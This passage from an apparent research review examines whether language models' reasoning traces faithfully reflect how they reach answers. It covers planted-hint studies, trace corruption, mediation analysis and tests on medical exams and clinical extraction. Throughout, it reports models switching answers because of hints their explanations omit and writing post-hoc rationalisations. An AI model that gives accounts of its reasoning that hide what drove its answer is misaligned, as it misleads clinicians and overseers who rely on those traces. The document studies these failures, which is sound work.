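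The first of two possible problems is that the model may have settled on its answer before it writes any of the trace. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin that used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Probes that read the activations before the model began the trace predicted whether it would use a planted hint as accurately as a language model that read the whole trace. Probes applied after the trace were more accurate, so the early activations don't contain all the information that predicts whether the model uses the hint.

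The other possibility is that the answer depends on something the trace never mentions. Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and others, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. Part of the network worked like a lookup table for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60", while other parts did a more exact calculation. When it was asked how it got the answer, the model's explanation was the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying.

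Barez and colleagues think such gaps are partly built in, because a transformer runs many computations in parallel while a written explanation goes one step at a time. A model can also have several routes to the same answer, so blocking one may not change that answer. They point out that much of this evidence comes from small models.

### Planting a hint

The most common test adds a hint to the prompt. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer. Then they ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions it. The measure is

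$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose trace mentions the hint}}{\text{all switched answers}}$$

Suppose a model sees hints on 50 questions and switches to the hinted option on 20 of them. If 14 of those 20 traces mention the hint, the rate is 14/20, or 70%. The other 30 questions don't count because there is no sign that the hint affected the model's answers.

A low rate of mentioning the hint shows that traces leave out a cause that changed the answer, but a high rate is weaker evidence of faithfulness because a trace can mention the hint and still misdescribe everything else that led to the answer.

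Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, which Barez and colleagues summarise, they ordered the options in the prompt so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter on new questions, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it affected the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

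Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model. Training to reason therefore seems to make traces more informative, though still far from complete.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) has the broadest recent figures. In February and March 2026, Young ran 12 open reasoning models on 498 exam questions, using the Anthropic group's six types of hint with more explicit wording. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. That count leaves out one type of hint, which only reordered the options and rarely worked. The table shows six of the models. The first two columns of figures use two ways of deciding whether a trace counts as mentioning the hint. The last two use a simple keyword search, run separately on the trace and on the answer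 the user sees.

| Model | Strict judge (%) | Lenient method (%) | Keyword in trace (%) | Keyword in visible answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 94.7 | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 81.0 | 71.9 | 89.6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 79.9 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 37.1 | 59.5 | 29.8 |

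Over all 12 models the strict rate was 69.7%, so nearly a third of the traces did not give the hint as a reason. Model size explained almost none of the variation in this rate, but newer models did better than older ones from the same developer. DeepSeek's rate rose from 74.8% to 89.9%, and that of Alibaba's Qwen family from 56.3% to 68.3%. Young's 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 is almost twice the 39% from 2025. The more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a different judge could all have contributed to this difference.

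The strict rate also varied with the type of hint. It was 79% for hints claiming that someone had obtained the answer key without permission, 78% for hints about how an automatic grader worked, 54% for a professor's opinion, and 36% for claims that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. The last result may matter for self-verification, because if a model's earlier extraction influences the check, the trace probably won't mention it.

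Young also cites Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A cue such as "patients with chest pain often take aspirin" is usually helpful, so tests with misleading hints may overestimate how often a model would mention the shortcuts it takes in extraction.

### How the judge changes the rate

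It isn't always obvious whether a trace mentions a hint. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A list of 38 text patterns classified 74.4% of the traces as faithful. The same list, with a panel of three language models judging the traces that matched no pattern, classified 82.6% as faithful. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer, classified 69.7% as faithful. The last two are the lenient method and the strict judge in the table above.

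The choice of method also changes which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 with the lenient method and seventh with the strict judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B went from ninth to third. These results contradict the claim in *Lie to Me* that the rankings are stable across the two methods.

Most of the disagreement concerns traces that mention a professor's suggested answer, work through the chemistry, and arrive at the same answer "independently". The lenient method counts these as faithful because its pattern list matches the word "professor". The strict judge counts them as unfaithful on the grounds that they present the professor's view as incidental. On professor hints, 883 traces passed the lenient method and failed the strict one, while only 2 did the reverse.

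Young considers both readings defensible, but the strict one fits the definition of faithfulness better here. In every case in the set, the model gave a different answer without the hint and switched to the hinted option with it. If its analysis had been independent of the hint, it should have led to the same answer both times. The lenient rate is still useful, because a reader who sees the professor mentioned at least knows that the hint was there.

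Nobody labelled these traces by hand, so the study can't show which method makes fewer mistakes. Comparing rates from different studies is risky unless the studies used the same judge and the same hints.

### Cutting and corrupting the trace

A second approach is to edit the trace while keeping the question the same. If the model gives the same answer whatever the trace contains, the trace didn't produce the answer.

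In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each reasoning trace after every sentence and asked the model for an answer at each point. Having the full trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

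Another test is to insert a mistake into the reasoning trace. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, and the model must find what share of the whole population owns at least four. When the 24% in the trace was changed to 20%, the model continued from the altered figure, got 6% instead of 7.2%, and chose the closest wrong option.

Two further edits tested whether the trace helps in some way that readers can't see. Replacing the trace with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so the extra computing time alone didn't explain the benefit. Rewording the trace left accuracy about the same, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording. Larger models relied less on their traces on most tasks.

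A model can rely heavily on its reasoning trace even when the trace barely improves accuracy. On one set of logic questions, writing a trace raised accuracy by only one point, yet cutting the trace changed more answers than on any other set except algebra. A trace that adds little to an F1 score could therefore still determine individual answers.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, repeated the idea with newer but small open models. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its trace, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer. These are the percentages of altered traces that ended in a wrong answer:

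| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 3.9 | 12.4 | 5.1 |
| Exam knowledge | 22.3 | 62.8 | 2.7 |
| Hard reasoning | 40.9 | 65.5 | 16.8 |

On school mathematics, Gemma usually reached the right answer despite the altered step, but on hard questions it often followed the step. The type of error could have explained this difference, because the errors planted in the mathematics problems were numbers and the others were mostly false statements. Jia and Mu tested this by planting numerical errors in harder arithmetic problems too, and Gemma followed 64.5% of them. Whether a model follows an altered step therefore seems to depend on how difficult the task is for that model.

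The gap is probably smaller than the table suggests. Two people labelled a random sample of Gemma's results and found that it had followed the error in 24% of the hard reasoning cases, compared with 44% in the automatic labels. The scoring program had marked some correct answers as wrong. The order of the three sets stayed the same, with 15% for exam knowledge and 0% for school mathematics.

DeepSeek's distilled model followed far fewer planted errors, perhaps because it was trained to check earlier steps. This makes its output more reliable, but the edit test then finds less dependence on the trace. A model that detects a planted error and returns to the question isn't being unfaithful. Even ignoring the error doesn't prove that the original trace was false, since the model may have computed the same steps internally. Barez and colleagues add that the model would never have written the edited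 trace itself, so its reaction may be atypical.

These results suggest that the value of a trace in extraction varies by field. When a model only copies a dose, the trace probably doesn't affect the answer, but a small model may need to write down the steps to calculate a date. Jia and Mu see a problem for live monitoring, because on hard tasks a wrong step leads straight to a wrong answer before a monitor can act. This matters less for a research database, where a person can read the trace before anyone uses the entry.

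### Changing the note

Planted hints are artificial, and a hospital is more likely to worry about cues in real notes. Researchers can find these cues directly by editing the note. Suppose a model lists aspirin as current and its trace cites only the sentence about starting aspirin. A researcher can delete the mention of chest pain and run the model again. If aspirin disappears from the list, the chest pain influenced the answer and the trace left it out. If the researcher instead changes "Started" to "Stopped" and the list stays the same, the trace cited a reason that did not affect the answer.

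Researchers have used versions of this approach since at least 2023. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe tests that insert words that change a model's answer and then check whether its explanation reflects them. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to whole concepts in the input, comparing those that affect the answer with those the explanation presents as important.

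Unlike the hint test, this test can find both omitted causes and invented ones. But someone has to guess which concepts to change, and the edited note has to stay realistic, because an odd sentence may change the model's answer for reasons unrelated to the concept. Answers can also vary from run to run, so a single changed answer means little unless the test is repeated.

Another test doesn't require guessing what caused the model's answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and wrote a reasonable-looking argument each time. The two answers can't both be right, and if a model favors "yes" across many pairs, that preference explains its answers better than its arguments do.

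An extraction team could ask whether the patient currently takes aspirin and, separately, whether the patient has stopped taking it. A model that answers yes to both has given at least one bad reason. But a model with a consistent bias, such as assuming that everyone with chest pain takes aspirin, would answer yes and then no, so the paired questions wouldn't expose the bias. Deleting the mention of chest pain from the note and asking again would.

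Arcuschin and colleagues also found errors in traces that are later corrected with no explanation. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 but later uses the correct length, 13, in a sum. The trace can't be a full account of how the model got the right answer, and a careful reader could see this without running a test.

### Measuring how much passes through the trace

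A hint can affect an answer directly, or it can first change the trace, which then changes the answer. Mediation analysis, a method from causal statistics, separates the two. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the trace that the model writes for it. Let $x_h$ be the same question with a hint and $c_h$ the trace that the model writes when it sees the hint. If $p_h$ is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, Zaman and Srivastava compute, averaged over many questions,

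$$\text{direct effect} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)$$

One measures the direct effect by adding the hint while keeping the old trace, and the indirect effect by removing the hint and inserting the trace the model wrote when the hint was present.

Suppose the question is whether aspirin is current or stopped, and the hint is that a senior doctor thinks the patient stopped it. Without the hint, the model gives "stopped" a probability of 0.10. Adding the hint but keeping the old trace, generated without it, raises the probability to 0.30. Removing the hint but using the new trace, generated with it, gives 0.45. The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.35, so more of the hint's influence comes through the trace. This can happen even if the new trace never mentions the doctor, for instance if it attributes the dose to an old prescription.

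Zaman and Srivastava applied this to traces in which three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters didn't mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every model and task. When the prompt contained the answer as hidden-looking metadata, the direct effect was usually larger. For Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, meaning the traces written with that hint made the hinted answer less likely.

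An indirect effect shows that the trace influences the answer, but not that it states the model's real reasons. If a model takes its answer from the hint and then writes an argument for it, inserting that argument after the original question would raise the probability of the hinted answer, because the argument itself supports that answer. The measured indirect effect would be large even though the argument was a rationalisation.

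### Is a reasoning trace an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace alone isn't enough to explain a model's answer. Their position paper takes most of its evidence from the studies by other groups described above, but it adds a survey of 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that use chain-of-thought reasoning. GPT-4o classified 21.7% of these papers, including 14 of the 35 medical ones, as relying on the trace as an account of what the model computes, either in their methods or in arguments about safety. Barez and colleagues want researchers to test faithfulness before making such claims and to report the results.

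Zaman and Srivastava, replying to an earlier version of the same paper, argue that the case against traces relies too heavily on planted hints. They say that a trace that leaves out a hint may only be incomplete, as any short explanation must be.

They first repeated the hint test, which at least 80% of the traces from their three small models failed. They then ran two other tests on the failed traces. The first replaces the trace with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. It changed for more than 20% of the traces in many settings, and for up to 60% in one. The second retrains the model to forget a single reasoning step and checks whether it answers differently when it writes no trace. For one of the Llama models, at least half of the traces that this test could assess contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. But a trace passes if forgetting any one of its steps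 changes the answer, so traces with more steps pass more easily.

Their third experiment sampled 128 traces per question and asked how likely it is that at least one of $k$ traces mentions the hint. If $m$ of $n$ sampled traces mention it, this is

$$1 - \binom{n-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With professor hints, the figure came close to 90% for one model at $k = 16$ but stayed below 50% for the other two. Zaman and Srivastava take the steady rise as evidence that the model was using the hint all along but often failed to write it down.

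The formula doesn't support that reading, because its result can never fall as $k$ grows. If 2 of 10 traces mention the hint, the result is 20% for one trace and 78% for five, whatever caused the two mentions. A better argument is that the figure barely rose for metadata hints and for hints that marked the answer with black squares, so the models seemed to treat some hints differently. But a very low chance of mentioning those hints would also give a nearly flat line. Someone checking an extraction usually has one trace, so the figure that matters is the one for a single trace.

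The judge in this study was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the traces it counted as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the traces that mentioned it. These errors roughly cancel in the total count, but they make the verdict on any single trace unreliable, and the follow-up tests depend on those verdicts. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of these tests using only traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

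The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem and that a trace needn't describe every computation. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all traces are faithful, and they also recommend combining several tests. They disagree mainly about omissions. A trace that omits a critical cause is unfaithful under the four-part definition, whereas Zaman and Srivastava hold that it may be faithful but incomplete.

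The stricter view is more useful for auditing an extraction system. The replies show convincingly that many traces affect the answer, so they can't all be dismissed as decoration. But a hint that flips the answer is a critical cause by any standard. If a model lists aspirin because of the chest pain, a trace that never mentions the chest pain leaves out the rule the auditor is looking for, even if the trace affects the answer.

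### Tests that look inside the model

All the tests so far except the forgetting test look only at the model's inputs and outputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares tests that edit the trace with tests that make the model forget a step, by training models to do better on one kind and measuring how they do on the other. It concludes that the two kinds of faithfulness are related but asymmetric, so a good result on one test can't replace the other.

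Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate what each layer of the network computes into words at each token of the model's trace. A classifier then uses these descriptions to detect where the trace becomes unfaithful. This could reveal causes that no one thought to test. But the classifier learns from labelled traces, so it can't be more trustworthy than the method that produced the labels.

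### When the full trace isn't available

Some companies show users only a summary of a reasoning model's trace. If the summary leaves out a hint, a researcher can't tell whether the trace mentioned it. In Young's keyword search across 12 models, about 87.5% of the traces contained words related to the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the visible answers. GPT-OSS-120B had such words in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. A good summary might keep more than a visible answer does, but a reader who sees only the answer can miss most of the evidence.

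What a team can test therefore depends on its access to the model:

| Test | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Planted hint | The full trace |
| Cutting or corrupting the trace | The full trace, and a way to make the model continue from an edited version |
| Mediation | The same, plus the probability of each answer or many repeated runs |
| Forgetting a step, reading the layers | The model's weights |
| Changing the note | Only inputs and outputs |
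| Paired questions | Only inputs and outputs |

A hospital can run all six tests on an open model hosted on its own machines. With a closed model that shows only summaries of its reasoning, the hospital can still change the note or reverse the question and compare the results with the rationale its staff see. This would test the summary and the trace together, which is reasonable if clinicians will rely on the summary.

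## Are rationales for clinical text faithful?

Almost all the medical evidence on faithfulness comes from exam questions, where a model reads a short case, chooses among four or five answers and explains its choice. The model usually gives the same answer after researchers delete a fact that its explanation cites, and it often follows a planted hint without mentioning it. No one seems to have published a test of this kind on the reasons a language model writes for a clinical extraction. The exam results apply only in part to extraction, where, unlike in an exam, the answer is usually stated in the text.

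### Deleting the facts that a model cites

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions from MedQA, which is modelled on the US medical licensing exam. Each model was asked for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The team then replaced one quotation at a time with the word "REDACTED" and asked the question again. They counted a step as causal if redacting its quotation changed the answer.

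| Percentage of | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions right before any removal | 92 | 86 | 89 |
| Removals that changed the answer | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Removals that made a right answer wrong | 5 | 11 | 9 |
| Removals that made a wrong answer right | 31 | 14 | 22 |

Afolabi and colleagues take the low rate of changed answers as a sign that the models often justify an answer after choosing it. They also write that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but the percentages they compare have different bases. A typical removal corrected 31% of the 8 answers ChatGPT-5 had got wrong and spoiled 5% of the 92 it had got right, which means two or three answers corrected and four or five spoiled per 100 questions. Accuracy fell for all three models. Claude's drop is one point in the article's text and eight in its table, and only the eight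 fits the other figures.

The bigger weakness is that the team redacted the question and left the reasoning intact, so their test shows whether the model could do without one cited fact, not whether it follows its own steps. In their example, a baby has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells, and the right answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. After they redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still mentioned hospital stays "due to his bacterial infections", and all the other clues remained. A doctor who had used every clue would still give the same diagnosis. In their review *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) make the general point that removing one step can't show whether it was unnecessary or redundant.

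Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with decision support in mind. They gave 150 MedQA questions to six models, most of them open. Each model named about five clinical concepts behind its answer, and the team deleted each concept from the question in turn. The score is the share of cited concepts whose deletion changed the answer:

$$\text{score} = \frac{|\{c \in C : A(q \setminus c) \neq A(q)\}|}{|C|}$$

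Here $C$ is the set of cited concepts, $A(q)$ is the answer to question $q$, and $q \setminus c$ is the question without concept $c$. The average was 23.3%.

Bolla and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini reword each question three times without changing any facts, and they counted how often the answer stayed the same. They treat this as a separate measure of robustness, but it also works as a rough control for the deletions:

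| Model | Answer changed after a deletion (%) | Answer changed after rewording (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 33 | 14 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28 | 30 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 28 | 51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25 | 16 |
| MedGemma 27B | 23 | 10 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13 | 14 |

For three of the six models, harmless rewording changed the answer at least as often as deleting a cited fact did. The control is imperfect because rewording changes the whole question, while a deletion removes only a few words. Still, some of the 23.3% is probably ordinary instability, so the share of cited concepts that influenced the answer could be lower. It could also be higher because, as Bolla and colleagues acknowledge, the questions contain redundant clues. Two of the three concepts they count as causal in their worked example, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, don't appear in the case as printed in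 the article, so it is unclear what they deleted.

Deletions changed the answer about twice as often when the original answer was wrong (40% against 21%). Bolla and colleagues call this a "correctness paradox" and suggest that models reach right answers through shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that models were more often nearly undecided when they answered wrongly, so a small change to the text was enough to switch the answer. This would also explain why redactions corrected so many of ChatGPT-5's few wrong answers.

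Redundancy is a less convincing explanation when the reasoning itself ignores an edit. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) changes clinical details such as severity and negation, then checks both the new trace and the new answer. In about 73% of the edits it classes as destructive, the trace didn't reflect the change and the answer stayed the same. A model that still reasons as if the patient has a fever after "fever" is changed to "no fever" would be dangerous in extraction, where negation often determines the entry.

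### Hints in medical questions

Afolabi and colleagues also added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to the same 100 questions and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning. In one version the hint was right and in the other it was wrong. These are the percentages for wrong hints:

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no hint | 91 | 89 | 87 |
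| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26 | 20 | 13 |
| Chose the hinted wrong answer | 74 | 80 | 85 |
| Explanation mentions the hint | 0 | 51 | 0 |

Claude followed the wrong hint 80% of the time, whether or not its explanation mentioned the hint. When the hints were right, the models scored 99% to 100%, and none of their explanations, including Claude's, mentioned the hint.

Companies train these models to follow instructions, so it is not absurd for a model to obey a line that states the correct answer. Leaving that line out of the explanation is harder to defend. But the team saw only the short explanations, and the hint may have appeared in the longer traces that ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro don't show users. Young tested open models and found hint words far more often in their traces than in their visible answers. The zeros are therefore good evidence about the explanation a clinician would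 read but weak evidence about the hidden reasoning.

A subtler cue had almost no effect. The team put three worked examples before each question, all with B as the right answer. When the right answer to the new question was something else, the models chose B in only 1% to 2% of cases. A similar cue misled older models in tests by Turpin and colleagues. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that newer models are more robust or that these questions are too easy, and three examples may also be too few to establish a pattern.

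In *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested hints on a much larger scale. They built 1,304 questions from Chinese textbooks and licensing exams and added 500 from a public set. They paired each question with seven types of hint, each in two versions that favoured different options. The types included a user's suggestion, a supposed guideline, a highlighted option, and a claim that the model had already given the hinted answer. Seven models from 2024 and 2025 gave about 189,000 responses. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged whether each response acknowledged the hint, and people checked a sample of its judgements.

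QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, scored up to 84% on acknowledging hints, while GPT-4o scored 20% to 30%. Without hints, GPT-4o was the most accurate model (82.8%) and QwQ-32B the least (78.2%), so a hospital that chose between them by exam score would get the one that acknowledged hints less often. Ji and colleagues excluded OpenAI's o4-mini, which often refused to show its reasoning, from this comparison.

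It is unclear what the percentages measure. The printed formula counts responses in which the model both switched to the hinted answer and acknowledged the hint, as a share of all responses. QwQ-32B could then reach 84% only if it switched its answer for at least 84% of hints, but it switched less often than average. The reported figures make sense only as shares of the switched answers. This matters for one of the worst results, an acknowledgement rate below 10% for claims about the model's earlier answer. Such claims rarely changed answers, so the printed formula would produce a low number even if the model acknowledged every hint that changed its answer. Young's tests support the result, since they also found that models mentioned this type of hint least.

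### Facts that count and facts that get mentioned

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, have the most careful design of these studies. For the medical part, they took 30 MedQA questions that describe a patient. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question and rewrote the question without each one. The model under test then answered every version 50 times. The effect of concept $c$ in question $x$ is

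$$CE(x,c) = D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid x_{-c}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

where $P(Y \mid x)$ is the distribution of the model's answers, $x_{-c}$ is the question without the concept, and $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. A second number, $EE(x,c)$, is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across all the concepts in a question. It is 1 if the explanations cite concepts exactly in proportion to their effect, and around 0 if the citations have nothing to do with the effects.

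GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The 90% intervals are wide (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the order of the three could be due to chance. All the models date from mid-2024 or earlier.

One question concerns a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, denies being underweight and refuses food. It asks for the best long-term treatment.

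| Concept | Effect, Claude | Cited by Claude | Effect, GPT-4o | Cited by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is alert and oriented | 0.32 | 0% | 0.04 | 10% |
| Her vital signs | 0.07 | 100% | 0.04 | 40% |
| She refuses further treatment | 0.10 | 96% | 0.02 | 44% |

Claude's answers depended most on the patient's mental state, which none of its explanations mentioned. The dependence may be medically sensible, since mental state bears on whether she needs a psychiatric ward. GPT-4o also scored low on this question, at 0.13, but that score means little because GPT-4o's effects are all tiny, and a correlation gives a difference between 0.02 and 0.04 as much weight as one between 0.2 and 0.4.

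Repeating each version 50 times, which neither of the deletion studies did, helps distinguish real effects from random variation. Redundancy remains a problem, because when one of two related concepts is deleted, the model can still use the other. Matton and colleagues say that their method sometimes fails on such pairs and suggest deleting several concepts together.

### What the ratings measured

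Afolabi and colleagues also had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the three models' answers to 30 posts from a medical forum on Reddit. The raters scored every answer from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote it.

| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
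| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

Physicians' ratings of the three models differed by half a point on accuracy and more than a point on completeness, while laypeople trusted all three almost equally. For ChatGPT-5, answers that physicians considered more accurate tended to be harder for laypeople to understand (a correlation of −0.37 over 30 posts). Agreement among raters was only moderate in both groups.

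The abstract describes the physicians' scores as assessments of faithfulness, but the prompt asked for a concise answer to the patient and did not ask for reasoning, and the ratings don't measure how a model reached its answer. The ratings show that readers without medical training judge accuracy poorly. Even a physician can't judge faithfulness by reading, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue.

### The nearest evidence on extraction

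*Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks* (Li and Zhu, 2026) is the closest study by subject. It had GPT-3.5 explain its extractions on six English and Chinese datasets. Experts read 200 samples from each dataset and judged the explanations faithful to the input text in 91% to 96% of them. In the same tests, GPT-3.5's strict F1 ranged from 9.9 to 39.8 out of 100, while fine-tuned BERT models scored 58.6 to 78.9, so the explanations could be true to the text while the extractions were mostly wrong. The experts judged whether the explanations were grounded, as this report uses the term, but the study did not change inputs to test what the model relied on. GPT-3.5 also rated its confidence at about 80 out of 100 whether it was right or wrong.

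Diagnosis coding, in which a model assigns standard disease codes to a note, has a more causal tradition. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) applies two older measures to the words in the note that supposedly explain a code. If $f(x)$ is the model's score on the full note $x$, and $r$ is the set of cited words, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

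A faithful set of words has high comprehensiveness, because the score falls when they are removed, and low sufficiency, because the score barely changes when only they are kept. These rationales are highlighted words, so the measures don't test written reasoning. *Complete Evidence Extraction with Model Ensembles* (2025), another coding project, uses the word "evidence" instead of "explanation" because evidence for a code need not show how the model arrived at it.

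*SAE-Audit* (2026) applied the deletion test to quotations from clinical trial protocols. Models predicted whether each of 250 trials would finish and how many patients it would enrol, giving up to five verbatim quotations as evidence. When the quotations were deleted from the protocol, DeepSeek's v4-flash model gave exactly the same probability for 37% of the protocols. Protocols are repetitive, so redundancy may again account for part of this. The models were also forecasting outcomes that the protocol doesn't contain.

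### What carries over from exams

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes unfaithful reasoning as a shortcut from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the trace. The shortcut is hard to take on an exam question, because the model has to combine clues with medical knowledge to reach a diagnosis that the text never names. In extraction, the model can take it by copying. To fill in the dose of aspirin in the example note, a model needs only the words "81 mg", so whatever it writes beforehand may have no effect on the answer.

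The 10% and 23% figures therefore shouldn't transfer to simple lookups. If "two days ago" is the note's only mention of the onset, deleting it will force even a model that ignores its own trace to change its answer. An extraction model would pass this deletion test easily, but passing would show only that the model had read those words.

Without a test, even a correct quotation is weak evidence that the model based its answer on the quoted text. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that already knows the capital of Germany and then cites a document that happens to agree. Similarly, the usual low dose of aspirin in the United States is 81 mg, so a model could write that dose from habit and find a supporting sentence in the note afterwards. The same habit could produce the wrong dose when a note says 162 mg.

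The exam results probably do carry over to entries that a model has to infer. Deciding that a patient has diabetes because the drug list includes metformin resembles an exam question, and so does estimating how well a patient functions from a mention of a walking aid. The hint results carry over wherever the prompt already contains a possible answer, such as in an old problem list or the output of an earlier extraction. If last year's problem list includes diabetes, the model may copy it and then cite the metformin as its reason. A team can test for this by adding a wrong diagnosis to the list.

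Extraction is also much easier to test than diagnosis. Matton and colleagues only deleted medical concepts, because it is hard to tell how a small change in a measurement should affect the right answer. If "two days ago" becomes "five days ago", the correct new onset is clear, and a program can score it. Editing notes in bulk is also practical. *DeVisE* (2025) describes 166,731 edited versions of clinical notes, each with one change to a vital sign or to the patient's age, gender or ethnicity, and a standard file-comparison program checked that nothing else had changed. The main source of error was the language model that located the vital signs to edit, which got about 5% of them wrong.

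### A test on the example note

Suppose a model reads "Chest pain began two days ago. No fever. Started aspirin 81 mg daily." It writes the trace "The note says chest pain began two days ago, so the onset is two days ago" and then the entry "onset: two days ago". Four changes would test whether the trace accounts for the entry:

| Change | Result | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The note now says "five days ago" | Trace and answer both change to five | The answer depends on the words the trace cites |
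| | The answer changes but the trace still has two | The answer didn't come from the trace |
| | Neither changes | The onset comes from somewhere else, such as a worked example in the prompt |
| The note now says "Fever for a week" instead of "No fever" | The onset stays at two days | No sign that the fever influences the onset |
| | The onset becomes a week | The trace omits a cause, if it still cites only the chest pain |
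| The note is unchanged, but the trace now says "five days ago" | The answer is five | The trace controls the answer, even against the note |
| | The answer is two | The model reread the note or never needed the trace |
| The model answers without a trace | The answer is the same | This entry doesn't need a trace |
| | The answer differs | The trace changes the answer, for better or worse |

The last two changes are more informative together. If the model ignores the altered trace and gives the same answer without one, the trace doesn't affect this entry, and a clinician should check the quotation instead. If the model follows the altered trace but can also answer without one, the trace can introduce errors without improving the answer, which would be a reason to turn it off for simple fields. If the model follows the altered trace and does worse without one, it relies on the trace, and reading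 it is worthwhile.

The last case is most likely for entries that need a calculation. Suppose the note is dated 10 March and the form asks for the date on which the pain began. Changing "two" days to "five" moves the right answer from 8 March to 5 March, and the trace contains a subtraction that a researcher can corrupt. This fits Jia and Mu's finding that models follow planted errors more often on hard tasks.

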